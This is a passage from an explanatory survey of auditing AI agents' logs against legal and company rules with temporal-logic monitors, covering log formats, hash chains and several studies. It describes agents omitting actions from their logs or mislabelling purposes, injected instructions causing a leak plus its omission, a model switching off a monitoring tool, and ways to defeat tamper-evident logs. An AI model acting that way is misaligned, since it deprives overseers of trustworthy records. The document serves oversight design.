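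HHS has proposed a more detailed security rule. ArentFox Schiff's *Proposed Changes to the HIPAA Security Rule* describes a new standard on audit trails and system logs that would require organizations to deploy technology that records and identifies activity in their systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has moved its target for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. The current rule remains in effect until then, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*.

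US broker-dealers have stricter rules on how they store records. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires them to preserve business communications and many other records. In 2022 the commission amended the rule to let firms keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. Both options protect a record after the firm has made it, but neither fills in details the firm left out, such as a purpose or customer name. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority's December 2025 report discusses records of AI agents' actions, but it only offers guidance on existing rules.

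### Fields that a formula needs

The formulas for Alice's bank, for payments and for health records need more facts than these logging rules list:

| Fact | Example of a rule that needs it | AI Act, most high-risk systems | AI Act, remote biometric identification | HIPAA § 164.312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Report a deposit within 15 days | Not listed | Start and end of each use | Not listed |
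| Actor | Nobody approves their own payment | Not listed | People who verify results | Unique identity for each user |
| Affected person | Delete a customer's data on request | Not listed | Input that led to a match | Not listed |
| Purpose | Disclose health data for treatment | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Approval | Authorize large transactions in advance | Not listed | Only the verification of results | Not listed |
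| Legal basis | Process data with consent or another ground | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Almost all logs include times, and most identify an account. Purpose and legal basis are the facts most likely to be missing, because engineers rarely need them to fix a fault.

Other laws can require records of some of these facts. For example, Article 7(1) of the GDPR means the bank should have a record of Alice's consent even if no AI law applies to its agent. But that record is probably in a different system from the agent's log, under a different customer number. The auditor has to join the two before running the consent rule.

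### An incident report within 72 hours

Some new laws on AI developers combine an exact deadline with a vague trigger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. The New York deadline is easy to formalize:

```
ALWAYS FORALL x.
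  critical_incident(x) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,72h] report_incident(x, new_york)
```

This rule needs timestamps in hours or finer units. If a developer rounded them to whole days and used the interval [0,3], a report of an incident at 4 p.m. on Friday could arrive just before midnight on Monday, almost 80 hours later, and still pass. The bank's reporting rule needed timestamps rounded to whole days, because its 15 days were calendar days.

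Deciding when critical_incident(x) occurs is harder. Suppose a model switches off a monitoring tool on Monday. An engineer notices on Wednesday, a review concludes on Friday that the incident was critical, and the developer reports it on Sunday, with each event at 9 a.m.

| Event that starts the 72 hours | Deadline (9 a.m.) | Report on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| The model's action on Monday | Thursday | Violation |
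| The engineer's discovery on Wednesday | Saturday | Violation |
| The review's conclusion on Friday | Monday | Passes |

Under a 15-day limit, the verdict would be the same from any of these starting points. For the shorter limit, the developer should log all three events separately, so that a lawyer can use the statute's wording to choose the right one without reconstructing the dates.

If the formula relies on the review's conclusion, a developer that never classes anything as critical will always pass, like the bank that never flagged a deposit. A second rule can at least require a decision:

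```
ALWAYS FORALL x.
  alert(x) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,24h] EXISTS c. classify(x, c)
```

This internal control requires staff to classify every alert within a day. An auditor can review a sample of the alerts they classed as minor. The monitor still cannot check whether a classification was right, or detect an incident that set off no alert.

### Proposed log formats

Help Net Security reported in spring 2026 that two standards for AI logging, ISO/IEC DIS 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were still drafts. Individuals have made more detailed proposals for agents in two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and neither had formal standing as a standard.

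*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record with eleven mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the session, the type of action and its outcome. The March version expired on September 29, 2026. Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with the AI Act, but wrongly says that Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognized standards, when it lists only the purposes that logs must serve.

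For privacy, the format stores codes in place of the data that an agent handles. A hash function called SHA-256 turns any text into a 64-character code, and even a small change to the text gives a different code. An abridged record of the unlawful sharing on day 8 might look like this:

```
timestamp:        day 8, 10:15:07
agent_id:         urn:agent:service.bank.example
action_type:      tool_call
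tool_name:        export_list
parameters_hash:  9c41... (64 characters)
outcome:          success
```

A monitor cannot derive share(alice, marketing) from this record, because the customer and the list appear only inside the hash. The format also has no field for the affected person, the purpose or the legal basis. An optional field names the language model. The bank would need that field to check whether the same model requested and approved a payment.

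The hashes are useful if the bank also keeps the original parameters somewhere else. An auditor can then hash the bank's copy and compare the hashes to see whether the copy has changed. But the hashes may protect privacy less than they seem to. If the parameters consist of one of 10 million customer numbers and one of 100 lists, a computer could try all billion combinations in minutes. The log would then be unsafe to publish, even though auditors couldn't read the parameters directly from it.

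Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose four types of record, linked by a shared identifier:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals |
| Action | What the agent did, recorded where the action took effect |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and within what limits |
| Authorization transition | Grants, approvals, revocations and expiries |

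This version expired on November 19, 2026. Its authorization records suit temporal formulas because the SINCE operator can be used to determine, from grants and revocations, what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. However, an agent's authorization differs from a customer's consent. The bank's agent may have had valid access to the marketing export on day 8 even though Alice had withdrawn her consent on day 5, so the bank would also have to log her withdrawal.

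### Who should write the record

Kuehlewind and Birkholz want the user's software, the agent and outside services to each record their part of an interaction. A separate auditing service would then store and sign the records. They argue that an agent's record of itself can be useful but cannot prove to an outsider what the agent did.

An agent may leave actions out of its log as well as mislabel their purpose. For example, hidden instructions in a document could make it both leak data and omit the leak from its log. If a bank rewards agents for having few violations, an agent may also learn that omitting an entry improves its score. Software outside the model's control can prevent these omissions by recording each tool call as it passes through.

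Who controls the signing key matters for the same reason. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a record. Sharif's optional signature uses the agent's own key, so anyone who takes over the agent's software may be able to sign false records. Help Net Security recommends a key that the agent does not hold. The article's author was developing a product that works this way, but the argument does not depend on it.

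### What tamper-evidence can prove

Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs. Many proposals nevertheless link records in a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the record before it. In Sharif's format, for record number N,

```
prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record N-1)
```

Suppose Alice's eight records form one chain, and someone at the bank deletes the day 5 record of her withdrawing consent. The day 6 record still contains the deleted record's hash, but it now follows the day 3 record, which has a different hash. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will notice the mismatch.

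But if the records are unsigned, the same person could recalculate the hashes in the five later records, and the altered chain would pass. Signatures prevent this only if that person cannot use the signing key. Alternatively, the bank can regularly send the latest hash to an outside register that only allows additions, which Kuehlewind and Birkholz call a transparency log.

Alice's events would probably fall into several sessions, and Sharif's format starts a new chain for each. The verification steps check one session at a time, so someone could delete the whole session from day 5 without breaking any other chain. An outside register would reveal the deletion if it listed every session.

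| What happens to the log | Unsigned hash chain | Chain with every session and its latest hash registered outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one record | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits a record and recalculates the later hashes | Missed | Detected, if registered before the edit |
| Someone deletes a whole session | Missed | Detected, if registered before the deletion |
| The software records a false purpose | Missed | Missed |
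| The software never records the action | Missed | Missed |

Kuehlewind and Birkholz add attestation, which is evidence about the software and configuration that produced a record. Attestation can show that the approved logging program was running, but not that it labels purposes correctly or captures every action.

A second log can help to find missing entries. If the marketing system records each customer whose data it receives from the agent, a monitor can compare the logs with this formula, which allows a day for delays:

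```
ALWAYS FORALL p.
  received(p, marketing) IMPLIES ONCE[0,1] share(p, marketing)
```

If the agent's software failed to log the sharing on day 8, the marketing system's entry would reveal the gap. This comparison works best when different people control the two logs, since an administrator who can edit both could delete the record of the sharing from each.

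## Experiments with temporal monitors on AI agent logs

Researchers have begun to test temporal monitors on AI agents, and the results depend heavily on what the agents' logs record. To enforce privacy policies, an early system, Maris (2025), called MonPoly from inside the software that runs a group of agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maris's developers tried it on three applications of their own, with 20 invented queries each. Larger studies followed, using test agents, simulations or published benchmark recordings, but none used the logs of agents that serve real customers.

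### Four GDPR principles on four agents

Kahani and colleagues tested their monitor on agents for an online shop, an airline, a clinic and new-customer sign-up at a bank. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each agent, the researchers wrote a policy listing the permitted purposes, the data each purpose needs, and the purpose each tool serves. The shop's policy, for example, links refunds to customer support, which needs only an email address and an order number.

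The monitor checks four rules. In simplified form, with c for a kind of data, u for a purpose and p for a person, they are

```
Consent:
  (use(c, u) AND NOT legitimate_interest(u)) IMPLIES ONCE consent(u)
Purpose limitation:
  use(c, u) IMPLIES declared(u)
Data minimization:
  use(c, u) IMPLIES necessary(c, u)
Erasure:
  disclose(p) IMPLIES NOT ONCE erase(p)
```

The monitor checks purpose limitation and data minimization by looking them up in the policy, so whoever writes the policy has to judge in advance which data each service needs.

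The consent rule, as printed, uses ONCE instead of SINCE, so it ignores withdrawals and would allow the sharing of Alice's data on day 8. The erasure rule has no deadline, because a deletion request in these tests deletes the data at once. The 2019 GDPR formulas covered both withdrawal and a 30-day limit.

For each agent and each rule, Kahani and colleagues ran 100 dialogues designed to cause a violation, or 1,600 in all. Half were machine-written variations on a few requests. The other half opened with published prompts others had written to make language models misbehave. The agents did not refuse requests, and they committed the intended violation in 1,033 of the dialogues.

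When events were extracted from the conversations without error, the monitor let none of these violations through. It also raised no false alarms in 400 lawful dialogues, including 200 in which the request resembled an attack, for instance because the customer volunteered sensitive data.

### Why the monitor scored perfectly

A separate program checked whether each attack had succeeded. For the consent attacks, it searched the events that the monitor had let through for a marketing call with no earlier consent, which is almost exactly what the consent rule forbids. Both programs also used the same policy, so if the events are labeled correctly, the monitor blocks whatever the other program would count as a success. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score holds "by construction". The score shows that the monitor's code works, but not that the agents complied with the GDPR.

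The researchers also wrote the four rules in MFOTL, and MonPoly found the same violations as their own monitor on all 400 traces. A version in Rego, which received the whole trace as input each time, agreed on all 720 traces. These comparisons cannot reveal mistakes in event extraction, because all three versions read the same extracted events and a mistake would affect them equally.

A more independent check used a language model that read the GDPR's text instead of the formulas. It judged a sample of 251 violations:

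| Principle | Violations on which the model agreed |
|---|---|
| Erasure | 100% |
| Data minimization | 99% |
| Purpose limitation | 91% |
| Consent | 71% |
| All four | 88% |

The model also flagged a violation in 4% of the lawful dialogues. Kahani and colleagues attribute the low figure for consent to uncertainty about when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent. If so, better software would not remove the disagreement, because it concerns what the law requires. The judge was GPT-4o mini, the same model the agents used, so it is less independent than a lawyer or even a different model would be.

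### When extraction goes wrong

The monitor learns which kinds of data a message contains from a program that looks for patterns such as email addresses. To see how much this matters, Kahani and colleagues added random errors in two separate tests. One made the program overlook data, which caused missed violations. The other made it report data that was not there, which caused false alarms. The highest rates for any agent and rule were:

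| Error rate for each kind of data | Violations missed | Lawful dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The rate of false alarms varied widely between agents. At a 10% error rate, the monitor flagged 16% of the shop's lawful dialogues but none of the bank's, probably because the bank's agent needs most kinds of personal data. At the shop's rate, a firm whose agents hold a million conversations a day would have 160,000 to review.

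Random errors are also easier to tolerate than those of a real extraction program, which might always fail on one language or date format. Neither test changed the purpose of an event, so the monitor missed no violations of the purpose limitation rule even at a 50% error rate, although purposes are among the hardest facts to extract from an agent's log.

Checking took about two millionths of a second per event. Producing the events is the difficult and expensive part, as in the estimate for a large bank.

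### Five generic rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues ran no agents. They took recordings that other researchers had already published and checked them with MonPoly and a monitor of their own. The recordings came from three collections:

- AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in emails, web pages and other content can make an agent do something its user did not ask for.
- STAC contains 483 sequences of tool calls that look harmless one at a time but lead to a harmful last step.
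- R-Judge contains 571 records of agents' conduct, which people labeled as safe or unsafe.

The researchers wanted rules that would work for any agent. They chose five types of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. Each type needs an earlier approval. For deletions, the rule is

```
ALWAYS FORALL x. destructive(x) IMPLIES ONCE approved(x)
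```

| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, agents running GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | No harmless runs in the collection |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

These rates are too poor for a system that blocks actions, and the problem is worse when attacks are rare. In 1,000 runs with one successful attack, the rules would flag about 293 harmless runs and have a 30% chance of missing the attack. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the generic rules only to choose runs for human review.

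The rules failed to separate the two groups because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. ONCE approved(x) is therefore always false, and the formula flags every deletion. A list of forbidden keywords would give the same result without any temporal logic. In the banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of harmless runs, because banking agents move money as part of their normal work.

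R-Judge also shows that rules about types of action are poorly suited to detecting harm that lies in what the agent wrote. Most of its unsafe records involve this kind of harm, such as bad advice or leaked private information.

### Errors in the mapping

Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by type of action, using words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tools' names. Their list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge". Because "slack" contains "ack", the program treated a tool for inviting people to Slack, a workplace chat service, as an approval. Each call to that tool suppressed every later alarm in the run. The program also counted some tools that only looked up past transactions as payments, which caused false alarms.

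After the researchers corrected these mistakes, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. They classified 54 tools by hand, and the corrected program classified 47 of them the same way. Switching the mapping to the hand classifications, without changing the formulas, would have raised detection to 79.9% but also raised the share of harmless runs flagged to 43.9%.

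MonPoly itself was not the problem. On STAC it flagged 347 sequences, and so did the formally verified VeriMon and the independently written DejaVu.

### Tying a payment to a known payee

A rule can do better when the log holds some relevant history. AgentDojo's banking agent can look up past transactions, which name the accounts that the customer has dealt with before. Kekatos and colleagues used this to write a narrower rule:

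```
ALWAYS FORALL p. transfer(p) IMPLIES ONCE known_payee(p)
```

Suppose an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and pays a bill. The payment satisfies the rule if it goes to a supplier the customer has paid before, and violates it if it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The three tool calls are the same in both cases, so checking tool names alone cannot distinguish them.

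| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing message or file without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

On payments, the narrower rule flagged 6 of 25 harmless runs, whereas the broader rule flagged 11. This is a large improvement, but the sample is small. Better evidence that the narrower rule reduces false alarms comes from 700 harmless banking runs by many models, where it removed 75 alarms. It could not add any, because it flags a payment only when the broader rule does too.

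Some of the remaining alarms may be unavoidable. For example, a customer's first payment to a new plumber breaks this rule even though it is legitimate. A bank could ask the customer to confirm such payments and record the answer, but any monitor can give wrong results if its log is inaccurate.

### What the recordings leave out

Kekatos and colleagues then surveyed all three collections for the facts that temporal rules need. They counted how many runs or records contained each one:

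| Fact | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| State before and after the action | None | None | None |

Without timestamps, a monitor can check the order of the calls but not how much time passed between them, so none of these collections could be used to test a 15-day deadline. The researchers instead wrote short logs. In one, the rule is that consent lasts 24 hours, and an agent exports data 12 hours after the user consents and again 48 hours after. MonPoly passed the first export and flagged the second. This test confirms that the formula works as intended, but it doesn't measure how often real agents break such rules.

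To fill the gaps, Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event:

| Subject | Proposed fields |
|---|---|
| When, who and in which session | timestamp, actor, session_id |
| What the agent did | tool, action, object, recipient |
| Where information came from, and how far to trust it | source, trust_domain |
| Who allowed it | approval_id |
| What changed | state_before, state_after |

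Most of these twelve fields would be easy to record, because the software around an agent already has the information when the agent calls a tool. However, the list is designed for security and has no field for purpose or legal basis. An auditor could probably use these fields to check Alice's deposit against its reporting deadline. To make the consent rule checkable, the bank would also have to record that the agent shared her data for marketing, and log her consent and withdrawal as events.

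New log fields also stay empty if a run never produces the information they should hold. Each AgentDojo run contains only one user message, which sets the task. The agent cannot propose a payment and wait for the user's answer, so there is no approval to record.

For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, in which simulated customers talk to retail and airline agents. Under its written policies, the agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing any data. Customers spoke an average of about seven times per run, and they gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of runs, compared with 0.6% for STAC.

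The gap in the attack recordings therefore comes from how researchers designed those tests, and a better design could close it. But τ-bench has no labeled attacks, so researchers can't yet use it to measure detection. Its approvals also appear only in the text of the conversation, because none of its 26 tools records them. A monitor would need another program to find them, and that program would introduce errors.

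### Monitors against language-model judges

An auditor could ask a language model to read the log, without writing formulas. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with their system, TRAC. In TRAC, a language model labels what happened at each step, such as "the agent opened a door", and an ordinary program checks the labels against rules in propositional temporal logic.

The experiments used logs from three simulated settings: a delivery company with trucks, a cooking game and a science laboratory. The rules were ones such as "deliver package 2 before package 1" or "if you open a door, go through it in the next step". In all three settings, TRAC found violations more reliably than models used as judges. TRAC did better than the largest of these models even when it relied on a small model to label events.

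The models labeled 98% to 99% of facts correctly in the laboratory setting, but only 77% to 79% in the truck setting. The judges' main difficulty was with order and timing. Their results did not reliably improve even when the researchers gave them the correct labels for every step.

Alamdari and colleagues examined this in a simpler test, using invented logs in which each step described an animal, a shape, a color and a number. The models had to say whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about 10 steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. Leading models remained accurate on this rule at distances of up to 1,000 steps. Their accuracy fell only on a much more complicated rule, which any of 16 sequences of events could satisfy.

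This is good evidence for separating the two tasks, though it has limits. The correct answers in the comparison came from TRAC's own checking program with perfect labels, so a judge that interpreted the English rule in a different but reasonable way would be marked wrong. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also no longer the strongest, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes. A model that can run code could also write a short program to compare the dates, and that program would be a simple monitor.

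A second comparison shows how a formula can be the worse judge. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, asked agents where to find particular functions in 16 software projects. Their rule required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in something the agent had read:

```
FORALL e. in_answer(e) IMPLIES ONCE in_tool_output(e)
```

The rule passed 20.9% of 1,917 runs, while a language model that read the same logs found 6.4% of the answers fully supported. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, which is barely more than expected by chance because both rejected most answers. The rule's figure is higher partly because it passes any answer that contains no names or numbers, including a refusal. It can also pass an answer that makes a false claim about a file the agent did read, because it cannot examine the answer's meaning as the language model can.

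### Following a set procedure

The other experiments in *AgentLTL* test whether agents carry out a procedure in the right order. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models tasks with 2 to 50 required tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like tool_a, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge of a subject.

Every model did worst on the order of its tool calls. The models passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls, but usually did much better at choosing the right tool and filling in its arguments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the correct final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the sequence checks, so an audit of final answers alone would have missed nearly all of its ordering errors.

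Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often make calls in parallel that they should make one after another. How much this matters depends on the procedure. It may be harmless for two unrelated lookups. But if a medical agent orders a drug while it is still checking whether the patient can take it safely, it defeats the purpose of requiring the check first.

They also tried using the rules to correct agents. When the software blocked a wrong call with a warning but accepted it if the agent insisted, five of the seven models followed the procedures better. When it ended a run after repeated violations, three models did worse than with no enforcement. In another experiment, they trained a small model partly on its compliance score, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. A firm that trains an agent this way should hold some rules out of training for the audit, since the agent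 may have learned to satisfy the particular formulas used in training.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent. Each contract specifies what the agent must do and what it may assume about everything else, such as that a policy service returns valid data. If a rule fails because the service returned invalid data, ContrAgent's report does not attribute the failure to the agent. Two of the three authors work for Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

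They tested it on SOPBench, a benchmark with customer-service procedures for seven kinds of organization, including a bank, a library and a hotel. Some of the tasks are allowed under the procedure and others are not:

| Safeguard | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
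| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second language model stopped as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but it also stopped most of the allowed ones. The instructed agent completed 87% of allowed tasks when procedures had one or two conditions, but 18% when they had ten or more. With a weaker model, the instructed agent stopped 45% of forbidden tasks instead of 94%, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%.

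The auditing results are less impressive. Xiao and colleagues also ran the SOPBench rules on old logs from 23 models and detected about 75% of the runs that broke a procedure. For most models, they wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the compliant runs. Correcting the most important label in the logs hardly changed the detection rate. They conclude that the missed runs broke requirements their rules did not cover, so a better monitor would not have found them.

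Rules written for a particular purpose can find far more unsafe cases than generic ones. On the same 571 R-Judge records, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe cases and 97% of its alarms were correct, while the five rules of Kekatos and colleagues found 24%. Xiao and colleagues based ContrAgent's rules on R-Judge's own list of risks. An auditor who knows what to look for has the same advantage, but the rules might do less well on records from other sources.

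Another of their tests shows why violation counts must be interpreted carefully. They checked 4,464 recorded runs of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, against 37 rules from its customer-service policies. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the type of service, but it completed none of them all four times without breaking a rule.

Almost every successful run broke the same rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude completed 19% to 59% of tasks in all four attempts with no violations. o4-mini's lapses look more serious. In 46% of its successful runs on the telecom tasks, it acted before looking up the customer's data usage. An auditor should report violations rule by rule, because a single total would hide this difference.

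Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, the model has to write a different one. One of the rules for a retail agent is that it must identify a customer before it opens that customer's order:

```
open_order(o) IMPLIES ONCE EXISTS c. (identify(c) AND owner(o, c))
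```

On τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Like the perfect score in the GDPR study, the 100% largely follows from the design, because Agent-C only lets through calls that satisfy its rules. The increase in tasks completed within the policies, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, is more informative. It shows that a strict rule doesn't have to make an agent less useful if the agent can try something else.

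Agent-C can look up an order's owner in the shop's database at the time of the call. An auditor who has only the list of tool calls may be unable to check the same rule months later. For that check, the shop would have to log the owner with each call or keep old versions of its records.

### Law, company procedure and real use

| Study | What the rules express | Where the agents' actions came from | Treatment of time |
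|---|---|---|---|
| Kahani and colleagues | Four GDPR principles, simplified | Four test agents | Order only |
| Kekatos and colleagues | General security rules | Published benchmark recordings | Deadlines, but only on logs the researchers wrote |
| Alamdari and colleagues | Rules for games and simulations | Three simulated settings | Order and number of steps |
| Elkoussy and Perez | Procedures invented for the tests | Artificial tools and public software projects | Order only |
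| Xiao and colleagues | Mostly customer-service procedures | Benchmark tasks and recordings | Mostly order and counts |
| Kamath and colleagues | Retail and airline policies | Simulated customers | Order only |

Only the GDPR study tests legal rules, and those rules do not cover withdrawn consent or deadlines. No study checked a legal time limit against the real timestamps in an agent's log, so none tested rules like those on Alice's deposit and the deletion of her address.

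The strongest results come from company procedures, which are easier to monitor. A shop's procedure can name the tool that identifies a customer and the tool that opens an order, and both appear in the log under those names. The GDPR refers to consent, purposes and personal data, which someone first has to identify in a conversation. Kahani and colleagues expect their monitor's reliability to depend more on identifying these correctly than on the rules.
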